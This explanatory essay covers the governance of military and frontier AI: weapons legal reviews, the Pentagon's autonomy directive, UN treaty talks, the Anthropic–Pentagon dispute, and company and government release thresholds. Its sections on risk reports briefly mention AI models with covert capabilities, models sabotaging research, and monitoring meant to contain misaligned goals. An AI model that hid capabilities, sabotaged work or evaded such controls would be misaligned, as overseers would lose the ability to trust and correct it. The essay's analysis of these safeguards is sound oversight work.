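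The gap matters for systems such as Maven, the American military's main targeting software, which Palantir supplies. Newsweek's November 2026 article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* reported that Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours during the war on Iran that began that February. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. It is therefore not yet clear whether software caused the error or whether a better legal review would have prevented it.

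### When does a changed system count as new?

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons. A conventional weapon may stay the same for decades, but an AI system can change with every software update, and some keep learning after their operators switch them on.

Buchan would require another review only after a material change. Modifying an army's network-defence software so that it can also attack an enemy's network would require a new review, but making a drone lighter to save fuel would not. Other approaches are stricter. Britain's published policy requires further review after any change in a system's use or capability, and Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their working lives. Vestner and Borgesano (2025), in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms*, look for guidance in reviews of cyber weapons, which also change after their users first approve them.

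"Material" also admits degrees, so it has the same weakness as "child" in the philosophers' puzzle about vagueness. A targeting system might change slightly each night without any single change being material, yet after a year behave quite differently from the version that passed review. One remedy would be to compare each version with the one the reviewers approved instead of with the previous night's. The army could repeat the original tests every month and order a new review if, for example, the share of civilians that the system mistakes for fighters rose from 0.2% to 0.3%. The reviewers would have to choose the threshold, but could do so before anyone had an interest in keeping a particular update.

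A weapon can also need a new review even if it has not changed. Buchan argues that if a state joins a treaty restricting autonomous weapons, it has to check the ones it already owns.

### Should the review advise commanders?

Buchan's main proposal is that reviewers should inform the commanders who will use a weapon as well as decide whether they may have it. Judging an attack well takes both the reviewer's knowledge of how the system performed in tests and the commander's knowledge of who is in the area that day. For the machine-gun vehicle, the review would come with a checklist covering speed, terrain and weather.

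Buchan applies the idea to Where's Daddy?, an Israeli system that tracked suspected fighters to their homes. A person may be easier to hit at home than in a tunnel, but his family and neighbours are likely to be there too. Buchan would have reviewers warn commanders of this risk and require a careful estimate of civilian harm before each attack. Reviewers would also tell commanders to consider waiting until fewer people were nearby or using a smaller bomb.

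This is a sensible way to handle legal tests that depend on circumstances, and it protects the people at risk more than approval alone would. But it works only if commanders have time to follow the advice. A thousand targets in 24 hours averages one every 86 seconds. Many teams can work at once, so each may have much longer, but a reviewer who requires careful assessment should also ask how many assessments the staff can do in a day. The commander also remains the last check on an attack that he or she may badly want to make.

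### The American directive

The United States adds a separate approval for autonomous weapons. Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that the weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

The directive does not define "appropriate". In 2018 the United States told other governments that the word was flexible and that no single level of judgment suited every situation. The directive also does not require a person to approve each shot. A commander might exercise judgment by deciding where to send a drone, what it may attack and for how long, then let it choose the individual targets. The directive therefore does not ban autonomous weapons, although people often say it does.

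In place of a fixed level, the directive relies on named officials. As the Department of Defense describes it, senior officials must review any autonomous weapon that does not qualify for an exemption, both before development and before deployment. The 2023 version divides the signatures as follows:

| Stage | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Before formal development | The under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
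| Before fielding | The under secretaries for policy and for acquisition and sustainment, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |

The exemptions include weapons that defend bases or ships against sudden attacks while an operator supervises. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for an urgent military need, but cannot waive the ordinary legal review.

Requiring signatures from several offices makes it harder for one enthusiastic programme manager to field a weapon, but all the signatories work for the department that wants it. The department was also unwilling to say much about how it was carrying out these reviews, despite repeated questions from DefenseScoop (2023). The procedure may even make it easier for weapons to be approved. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision clarified the steps without adding major new limits, and Michael Klare of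 the Arms Control Association thought the revision was partly meant to tell project managers they could go ahead.

In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it annually after that. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the order as part of a wider push to adopt AI faster. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected in a letter to the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth. He credited the existing directive with ensuring that weapons work as intended, stay within a defined area, allow operators to stop them and resist enemy manipulation. He argued that a hasty rewrite could lead to the deaths of American troops or civilians in host countries, and that an ally might then close its bases to American forces. An adversary could also try to provoke such an accident.

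Annual review makes sense for a technology that changes this quickly, but it also gives each administration a regular chance to loosen the rules. The deadline fell on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

The Pentagon is also building an Autonomous Warfare Command to unite its scattered drone programmes. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reported that officials want it to start operating by October 2027 and will ask Congress to give it acquisition powers. If Congress doesn't act, Hegseth can delegate powers he already has. A command whose mission is to build unmanned weapons "rapidly" would then also help decide which ones to buy, so independent sign-off before fielding would matter more.

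### Should a treaty draw the line?

A treaty could replace some of these national judgments with a common rule. Governments have discussed one for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 agreement with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. UN Secretary-General António Guterres wanted negotiations on autonomous weapons to begin by the end of 2026.

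The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* supports a two-tier treaty. States would prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people directly, and would limit the types of target and the area, duration and scale of use for the rest. The ICRC argues that states can ban a weapon more easily before armies depend on it, as they did with blinding lasers, and that clear rules would save developers from expensive redesigns.

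The proposed ban on weapons that target people would be easier to apply than the proposed ban on unpredictable weapons. A reviewer can usually tell whether a weapon targets people or objects such as tanks, although tanks have people inside them. Unpredictability is a matter of degree, so unless the treaty defined "unpredictable", each state would decide for itself how much unpredictability to accept.

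Opponents would rather leave the decision with governments. Bot Mutiny's *Russia and US Seek to Block Binding Rules on Autonomous Weapons* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes the United States as largely favouring national controls in line with existing humanitarian law. Britain has also argued that existing law is sufficient. National reviewers can examine a particular weapon in detail and set conditions that suit it, whereas a treaty written in 2028 might ban a system that later turns out to protect civilians better than soldiers do. CSIS, writing about American policy rather than the treaty, reports that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous drones in Ukraine and learning from each engagement, so cautious countries may fall behind.

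These are good reasons for having national reviews, but weaker reasons for relying on them alone. Most states don't appear to hold reviews, and a state that does can interpret every doubtful word in its own favour. A new treaty wouldn't abolish the reviews either. Article 36 already requires members to check weapons against all the law that binds them, so a new protocol would give their reviewers another specific ban to apply.

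Supporters of binding rules had a large majority going into the CCW's Review Conference in Geneva in November 2026. *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), by Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that campaigns for a treaty, counted 130 countries in favour. But the CCW decides by consensus, so one country can block the rules.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the text changed during the last night. Løvold's organisation campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the result agrees with the Associated Press report in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Most states had backed a plan to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. To win over Russia and the United States, they first replaced "protocol" with "instrument", which need not be binding. At about two in the morning, the draft still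 called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate", and the prohibitions and restrictions had gone.

States therefore agreed to draw up an instrument by 2028 without deciding what it will contain or whether it will be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's senior disarmament official, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

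Supporters could instead use Article 8 of the convention, which lets a majority of the parties, meaning at least 65, have the Secretary-General convene a negotiating conference open to all states. That would avoid the veto at the start, but Russia and the United States could still refuse to join the resulting treaty. States that joined would have a clear limit and might put some pressure on others, while the countries with the most advanced weapons could continue to review their own.

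### Can a supplier set limits?

Governments would still decide how to use the weapons they buy, whether by treaty or by national review. In early 2026, Anthropic tried to keep part of that decision for itself.

According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon had adopted a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using Claude in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. In February and March, the Pentagon took what the association calls unprecedented coercive action. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which lets the government exclude the company's products from military contracts.

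The Pentagon had used two different laws to designate Anthropic, and the company's court challenges had mixed results. In August a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* reported that the company sought a rehearing on 13 October. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, noted that the ruling still stood in mid-November.

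The rulings concern the government's power to penalise a supplier and do not settle who ought to limit how the military uses AI. The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a government but not a company's executives. If each supplier sets its own limits, a commander could also be unsure which software he may use in an emergency. CSIS wants the military to own its most important software partly to insulate it from "CEO-level decisions".

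On the other side, "any lawful use" is a less definite limit than it sounds. The American government reviews its own weapons, keeps most of its reasoning secret and does not accept that Article 36 binds it. A supplier that agrees to the phrase therefore accepts a threshold that its customer will largely define. The supplier may also know better than the customer how often its model makes mistakes, and it seems reasonable for a company to refuse to sell a product for a task it thinks the product cannot do safely.

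Anthropic's limit was not precise either. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The Pentagon and Anthropic could therefore both promise not to use Claude in a fully autonomous weapon and still disagree about whether that promise covers a drone whose operator has two seconds to cancel a strike.

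A supplier can also find it hard to tell whether its customer is respecting a limit. Maven reportedly ran Claude at the time of the Minab strike. In June, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision in such strikes, but that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this one (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used*). Anthropic could enforce its limits more reliably if it could monitor or switch off its models during military operations, but that control would give the Pentagon a stronger reason to call the company a security risk.

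## How do AI companies decide whether a model may be released?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide whether to release a model under frameworks they wrote themselves. Each framework lists dangerous capabilities that a model might develop and the safeguards the company plans to apply once a model has them.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A risk threshold is a limit on the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, an American nuclear safety goal sets the limit for prompt deaths at 1 in 2 million a year for a person living near a plant. A capability threshold is a limit on what a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known weapon.

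Koessler and colleagues describe a model's capabilities as an imperfect proxy for its risk. The harm also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, how skilled they are and how well society has prepared. If the number of people trying to misuse it doubled, the risk would rise but the model's test scores would stay the same. AI companies still rely mostly on capability thresholds, because they can test what a model does far more reliably than they can estimate how many people it will hurt.

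When Koessler and colleagues examined the companies' policies in 2024, they found that the companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe and gave little attention to how likely that was. A threshold set this way can be too strict if, for example, attackers have no access to the model. Thresholds can also be inconsistent, because without a common measure of harm, a company might accept ten times as much risk from cyberattacks as from biological weapons without noticing.

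A company can use a risk threshold directly or indirectly. To use it directly, the company estimates the risk from each model before release and compares the estimate with the threshold. If the estimate is too high, the company adds safeguards and estimates again. Most other industries that use risk thresholds work like this. To use it indirectly, the company sets a capability threshold in advance by working out which capability would raise the risk to the risk threshold. It then only has to test models for that capability.

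### From a harm limit to a test score

Suppose a company decides to release a model only if doing so would add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people. The figures in this example are invented.

1. The company's analysts estimate that 20 groups a year seriously attempt such an attack, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without the model.
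2. They estimate that a quarter of the groups, or five, would use the model and get around its safeguards.
3. The five groups together may add 1 in 10,000, so the model may raise each group's chance by at most 1 in 50,000, which is 2 in 100,000.
4. Each group's chance may therefore rise from 1 to 3 in 100,000. The capability threshold is a threefold increase in success.
5. Nobody can test this with real attacks, so the company gives novices a harmless laboratory task that needs similar skills. Without the model, 10% of them succeed. If success at the task rises in proportion to success in a real attack, the cut-off is 30%.

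A tester who knows only the 30% figure can now assess every new model. But the figure depends on all the estimates behind it:

| Estimate changed | Permitted increase in success | Cut-off on the test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 times | 30% |
| 40 groups attempt an attack each year | 2 times | 20% |
| Only 1 group in 40 gets around the safeguards | 21 times | None: even a score of 100% would be within the limit |

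The last row shows why a company can't separate a capability threshold from its safeguards. If the safeguards were as good as that row assumes, the company could release a model that enabled every novice to succeed at the task. If the safeguards then failed unnoticed, the company would be far over its own limit.

Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly indirectly, and as one consideration among several. They argue that setting a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to declare a model's risk acceptable once the model is ready to sell. But a numerical limit also gives the company a reason to produce low risk estimates. In the example, an analyst who wanted a model to pass could make more optimistic assumptions about the safeguards without changing the harm limit.

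### Anthropic's thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework whose current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July. It has thresholds for two kinds of weapon, for misaligned AI systems that people rely on in high-stakes settings, and for the automation of research.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, covers models that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" to make or obtain such weapons and use them, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. The higher one, CB-2, covers models that can "functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that now limits the development of new weapons.

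Anthropic rewrote CB-2 in May 2026, and footnotes now narrow it. The attacker is a team with, for example, millions of dollars and members who recently earned doctorates at leading universities. The scarce experts number perhaps a few hundred worldwide. The weapon must be able to cause harm at least as bad as COVID-19. The comparison is with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so a model doesn't look less dangerous just because a competitor has released an equally helpful one.

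Even so, neither threshold includes a test score. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in high detail, ahead of time, which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. In terms of the example above, the company has published a verbal version of step 4, without the harm limit that comes before it or the final cut-off.

Even a model that crosses a threshold may be released. For CB-1, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its ASL-3 safeguards, which include filters that block dangerous answers, checks on users who ask for exemptions, and rewards for people who find ways around the filters. For CB-2, it promises to extend such protections to more uses of the model. The policy also makes stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". One is that, at CB-2, a developer should make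 a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The original 2023 policy was firmer. As GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts, the company then committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on its models. The report has to cover the residual risk, meaning the risk left after safeguards, and explain whether the benefits justify it. The policy sets out the following path:

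1. Anthropic's own experts assess the risks and draft the report.
2. Other employees look for gaps and weak methods. The company usually also asks outsiders it trusts for comments.
3. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about deployment and further development.
4. They then send the decision and the report to the board of directors and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in the company that can appoint some of its directors.

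If marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report. Anthropic might argue, for example, that a model is dangerous but adds little to the danger because competitors already sell similar ones. The extra check is sensible because this argument could justify almost any release once one careless competitor has released a similar model.

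Anthropic often releases new models between Risk Reports. If it considers a new model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, it must publish a separate analysis of the relevant risks, which can appear in the model's system card. The Responsible Scaling Officer approves the relevant deployment decisions.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) shows what the decision-makers receive. Its section on misalignment is structured like a safety case, with eight numbered claims that support a conclusion about overall risk. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Later claims are that, if a model did have bad goals, the company's monitoring and other controls would probably prevent a catastrophe. In the same section, Claude, the company's own model, reviews the assessment.

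Anthropic must obtain a full outside review only when its Risk Report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version omits so much that a reader could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. The company's own officers and governing bodies decide whether these conditions are met. The Trust can also request a review at any time, and it approves the choice of reviewers, who must have no financial interest in Anthropic. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report.

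The timing limits what a required review can do. The two executives approve the report before the board and the Trust receive it, and outside reviewers get it within a week of the board and the Trust. Anthropic then asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days. A critical review could embarrass the company or change its next decision, but the model may already be on sale by then. Anthropic says it will try to have outside reviews finished before the board and the Trust see the report, but this would still be after the executives' decision.

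### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for each of three risk categories: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that improve themselves. A model at the High level could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and a model at the Critical level could open up new ones. For biology, High means roughly that the model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known threat. Critical includes helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. These two biology levels closely resemble Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2.

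OpenAI's framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. This sets the severity part of a risk threshold, but the framework sets no limit on how likely such harm may be.

OpenAI requires adequate safeguards before it releases a model at the High level. For a model at the Critical level, it requires them during development as well, because thieves or its own staff could misuse the model before any customer has access. Staff write up the evidence on capabilities and safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of senior staff, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation to the chief executive, who decides or designates someone else to decide. A board committee oversees the process, and the board can reverse the decision.

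The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines "critical capability levels" for misuse, AI research and models that might undermine human control. The company also sets alert thresholds below these levels, so that staff have time to prepare before a model becomes dangerous. In 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one cyberattack level but not the level itself.

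When a model reaches a critical level for misuse, the company's staff prepare a safety case, and one of its governance bodies must find that case adequate before general release. The framework defines its misuse levels partly by how much expected harm the model would add, which reflects both likelihood and severity, but it again gives no number.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
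| Setter | The board, on a proposal from the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, after consulting the Trust | Company leadership, advised by the Safety Advisory Group | The company |
| Assessor | Internal experts | Internal teams, whose work the Safety Advisory Group reviews | Internal teams |
| Approver | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer; the board and the Trust as well if marginal risk plays a major role | The chief executive or a person he designates; the board can reverse the decision | An internal governance body |
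| Outside check | Review of Risk Reports in limited cases or at the Trust's request; a yearly check of procedure | Outside testing when the company thinks a release warrants it and finds it feasible | Outside testing at the company's choice |

In each column of the table, the first three rows name the same company. The companies differ mainly in how separate the final decision-makers are from the people who build and sell the models. Anthropic's Trust has no financial stake in a release, but its approval is necessary only when the company relies heavily on marginal risk. OpenAI's board can overrule the chief executive on any release decision, but only if it chooses to intervene.

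### Close calls on biology

The best-documented early decision under these frameworks came in May 2025, when Anthropic applied ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, although the model's uplift was about 10% below the limit. Under Anthropic's policy at the time, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made such decisions. Two months later, OpenAI similarly applied its High safeguards for biology to ChatGPT agent, a system that can carry out tasks on a computer, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

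By September 2026, Anthropic had little doubt left about the lower threshold, CB-1, and its system card that month for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having reached it. Anthropic was less sure about CB-2. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, also from September, the company judged "with some uncertainty" that the model fell short of that threshold.

Anthropic reached the same conclusion about Claude Mythos 5.2 in November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the main results from an exercise in which teams used the model to plan difficult scientific projects. One scenario concerned bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), and another rare-earth elements.

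- Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. For Opus 5.5 the figure was 8.4.
- Of the 32 participants in the two scenarios, 27 said that they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.
- No plan has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model often misjudged which technical details mattered, and overestimated how new its ideas were.

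The estimated time saved rose by almost 80% between the two models, but the low feasibility scores suggest that neither could yet replace a world-leading specialist, which supports Anthropic's decision. It is much harder to judge how close the decision was, because the company has not published a number of days or a feasibility score that would have put the model over the threshold. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the final decision on a model, could have set the threshold at 15 days or at 50.

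Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews most major system cards, agreed that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2, but he asked what higher number would have changed the answer. He described the company's method as collecting a lot of data and then deciding by "vibes", though he thought this usually led to good decisions. His larger worry was that the company may not recognise a model that can replace the expert until after its release, because each model does slightly better than the last and no single step may look big enough to matter.

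As with the two previous versions, Anthropic released the model to the public with extra safeguards under the name Fable 5.2, while organisations have to apply for Mythos 5.2, according to the company's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

### Can a model do its makers' research?

The decisions about automated research have been closer, and outsiders have disputed them more. In February 2026, the relevant threshold was roughly the ability to do all the work of an entry-level AI researcher. Anthropic (2026) determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross it, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and needed assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer again had final authority under the policy then in force. The company gave no margin comparable to the 10%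 for Opus 4. It published a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, rather than relying on the finding alone. It would have had to do much the same if the model had crossed the threshold.

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined Anthropic's wider case that the risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research was very low. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that Anthropic's report did not adequately support this claim, though the claim could still be true. METR (2026) said that it expected Anthropic to update the public report along the lines of its revised review, so the outside check had some effect.

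Under version 3.4, the threshold can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times their cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes in large part from automated research and seems likely to speed up progress further. "Doubling" means two years of normal progress in one. If models normally improve ninefold in a year, by a measure that combines computing power and better algorithms, they would improve 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled pace, not 18-fold. Doubling the pace of progress is also different from making each researcher twice as productive.

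In its August Risk Report, Anthropic put the acceleration below a factor of 2. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports METR's calculation that figures in the private version implied 1.97. That is 1.5% below 2, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in any such estimate. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed it.

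Anthropic said in its system card for Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, that it did not think the model had met the threshold but was uncertain. The next day, the company told investors in a filing that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. The two statements are compatible because the policy lets the company count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. Zinner points out that counting expected doublings helps the company avoid applying its safeguards late, because benchmark scores show faster progress only after the research behind it has happened.

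Outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen, and Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom. Meeting the threshold triggers the company's plans for this level, including detailed logs of all its critical AI development and Risk Reports with outside review, but it did not take Mythos 5.2 or Fable 5.2 off the market. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

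### The company as its own examiner

The obvious criticism of all three frameworks is that the company grades itself. It writes the threshold, chooses the tests, interprets the results and earns money if the model passes. Even an honest assessor who has to decide whether 15 working days amounts to replacing a world-leading expert could reach the answer that suits the company, and colleagues who want the model to succeed may find that answer reasonable.

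Safeguards raise the same problem. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes Anthropic's admission in August that filters meant to block help with biological weapons had been off for 11 months in work with contractors, a gap that covered 133 million exchanges. Anthropic downgraded its February verdict as a result, and it deserves credit for publishing the mistake. But that verdict had rested partly on safeguards that were not all working, and readers at the time had to trust the company's description of them.

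Anthropic accepts much of the criticism. It acknowledges in the policy that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and that the best solution would probably be for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and which arguments are adequate. Until then, it relies on publication, on internal reports that at least 200 employees can read in full, and on outside reviewers. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, adds that careful companies can raise standards elsewhere, because recruits and customers start to ask competitors for the same practices. OpenAI can also cite its board's power to overrule the chief executive and its use of outside testers.

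The companies' record gives this reply some support. Anthropic applied costly safeguards to Opus 4 when it could have relied on a score below the limit, and it declared that the research threshold had been met although no benchmark result required this. METR's reviewers, who had seen private evidence, agreed with the company that the risk from its mid-July models was low.

How much weight those reviews deserve depends on their terms, which have varied widely within a few months. METR (2026) was not paid for its assessment of Mythos 5.1 and relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. It could run a few of its own tests over 10 business days, and Anthropic could edit the published summary before METR signed off on it. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*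 (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions.

Since October, Anthropic has gone further by working with what Amodei calls embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's, who can find problems that the company did not think to include in a report. They were free to publish their main conclusions about risk in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable if faster progress is itself the danger, but the redactions mean that the public must trust METR's judgment instead of Anthropic's. Unlike Anthropic, METR does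 not sell the model, but it has no power to stop a release, so it is more like an FDA advisory committee than the FDA itself.

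## What do governments require before an AI model is released?

No law in the European Union or the United States requires a company to get government approval before releasing a general-purpose AI model. Legislators in the EU, California and New York have instead required developers to write down their own thresholds. Congress has passed nothing similar, but in June 2026 the US government used export controls to force two of Anthropic's models offline three days after their release.

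### Laws that leave the threshold to the developer

The EU's AI Act of 2024 has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act does not set a limit on acceptable risk.

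The European Commission published a Code of Practice in July 2025 that leaves this decision to the developer but prescribes how to make it. The Code is voluntary. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic signed it, while Meta refused and so has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act. The safety chapter covers four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control over a model, and harmful manipulation. For each one, a developer sets what the Code calls risk acceptance criteria:

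1. It divides the risk into measurable tiers, defined at least partly by what a model can do. The model must not yet have reached at least one of them.
2. It explains how it will use the tiers to decide whether a risk is acceptable, and why.
3. It adds a safety margin, because tests can miss capabilities and safeguards can fail.
4. It releases the model only if it judges the risks acceptable.

The requirement that thresholds be "measurable" could be hard to meet. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, might reasonably ask how anyone would measure Anthropic's higher threshold for biological weapons, which has no test score. But the Code gives no standard figure that the office could use instead.

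The developer sends the AI Office a report on the model at about the time of release and does not have to wait for a reply. After release, the Commission can test the model itself, call for safeguards if the test raises "serious and substantiated concern", and tell the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. Under the Act's timetable, the Commission gained these enforcement powers on 2 August 2026, although developers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply.

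California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties fall on companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. Each company must publish a framework that explains, among other things, how the company sets thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. Like OpenAI's definition of severe harm, this definition sets a minimum severity but no maximum likelihood.

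No Californian official can reject a framework or stop a release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that publishes no framework, misleads the public about catastrophic risk or breaks its own framework. Penalizing developers for breaking their own frameworks turns a voluntary promise into a legal duty, but it also gives them a reason to promise little. If a framework ruled out releasing any model that scored above 30% on a named test, the attorney general could prove a violation with the score alone. A promise not to release models that "significantly help" attackers would be harder to enforce, because the two sides could argue for years about what "significantly" means.

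New York's legislature first tried to set its own limit. The RAISE Act it passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of any model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law drops the ban and closely follows California's, but it sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting safety incidents and creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

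| | Who writes the threshold | Can the authority reject it? | Can the authority stop a release? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The developer | Not in advance, but the Commission can find later that the developer's assessment or safeguards break the Act | Not in advance, but the Commission can require a restriction or recall | Yes, with fines since August |
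| California | The developer | No | No | Yes |
| New York | The developer | No | No | No, it takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

The three laws also cover different models. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations falls under the strictest European rules but under neither state law. The state laws may not remain in their present form. The law firm Ropes & Gray notes that President Trump directed federal agencies in December 2025 to challenge state regulation of AI.

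### Federal testing and the June order

The federal government started with voluntary agreements. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small body within the Commerce Department, tests models for dangerous capabilities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, and that Anthropic and OpenAI, which had worked with the government since 2024, had renegotiated theirs.

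The older agreements gave the government access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the agreements did not make the results public or include every leading developer. CAISI assessed models under these agreements, but it had no threshold to apply and could not refuse a release.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that created a threshold. The text, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to develop a classified test of AI models' "advanced cyber capabilities", meaning roughly their skill at hacking. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides what result makes a model a "covered frontier model". Developers can then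 volunteer for a process with three stages:

1. The government gets access to the model for up to 30 days.
2. The developer releases it to "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, whom it has chosen together with the government.
3. The developer releases it more widely.

The 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, and the order sets no limit on the time between then and public release.

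The NSA's threshold determines which models enter the process, not which may be deployed. The order does not say what should happen if officials conclude after 30 days with a model that it is too dangerous to sell, and it does not authorise them to stop the sale. It says it does not create any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the order, describes the scheme as an "early look" at powerful models.

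The test also covers only hacking. If a model were excellent at designing viruses and poor at finding software flaws, it would not qualify.

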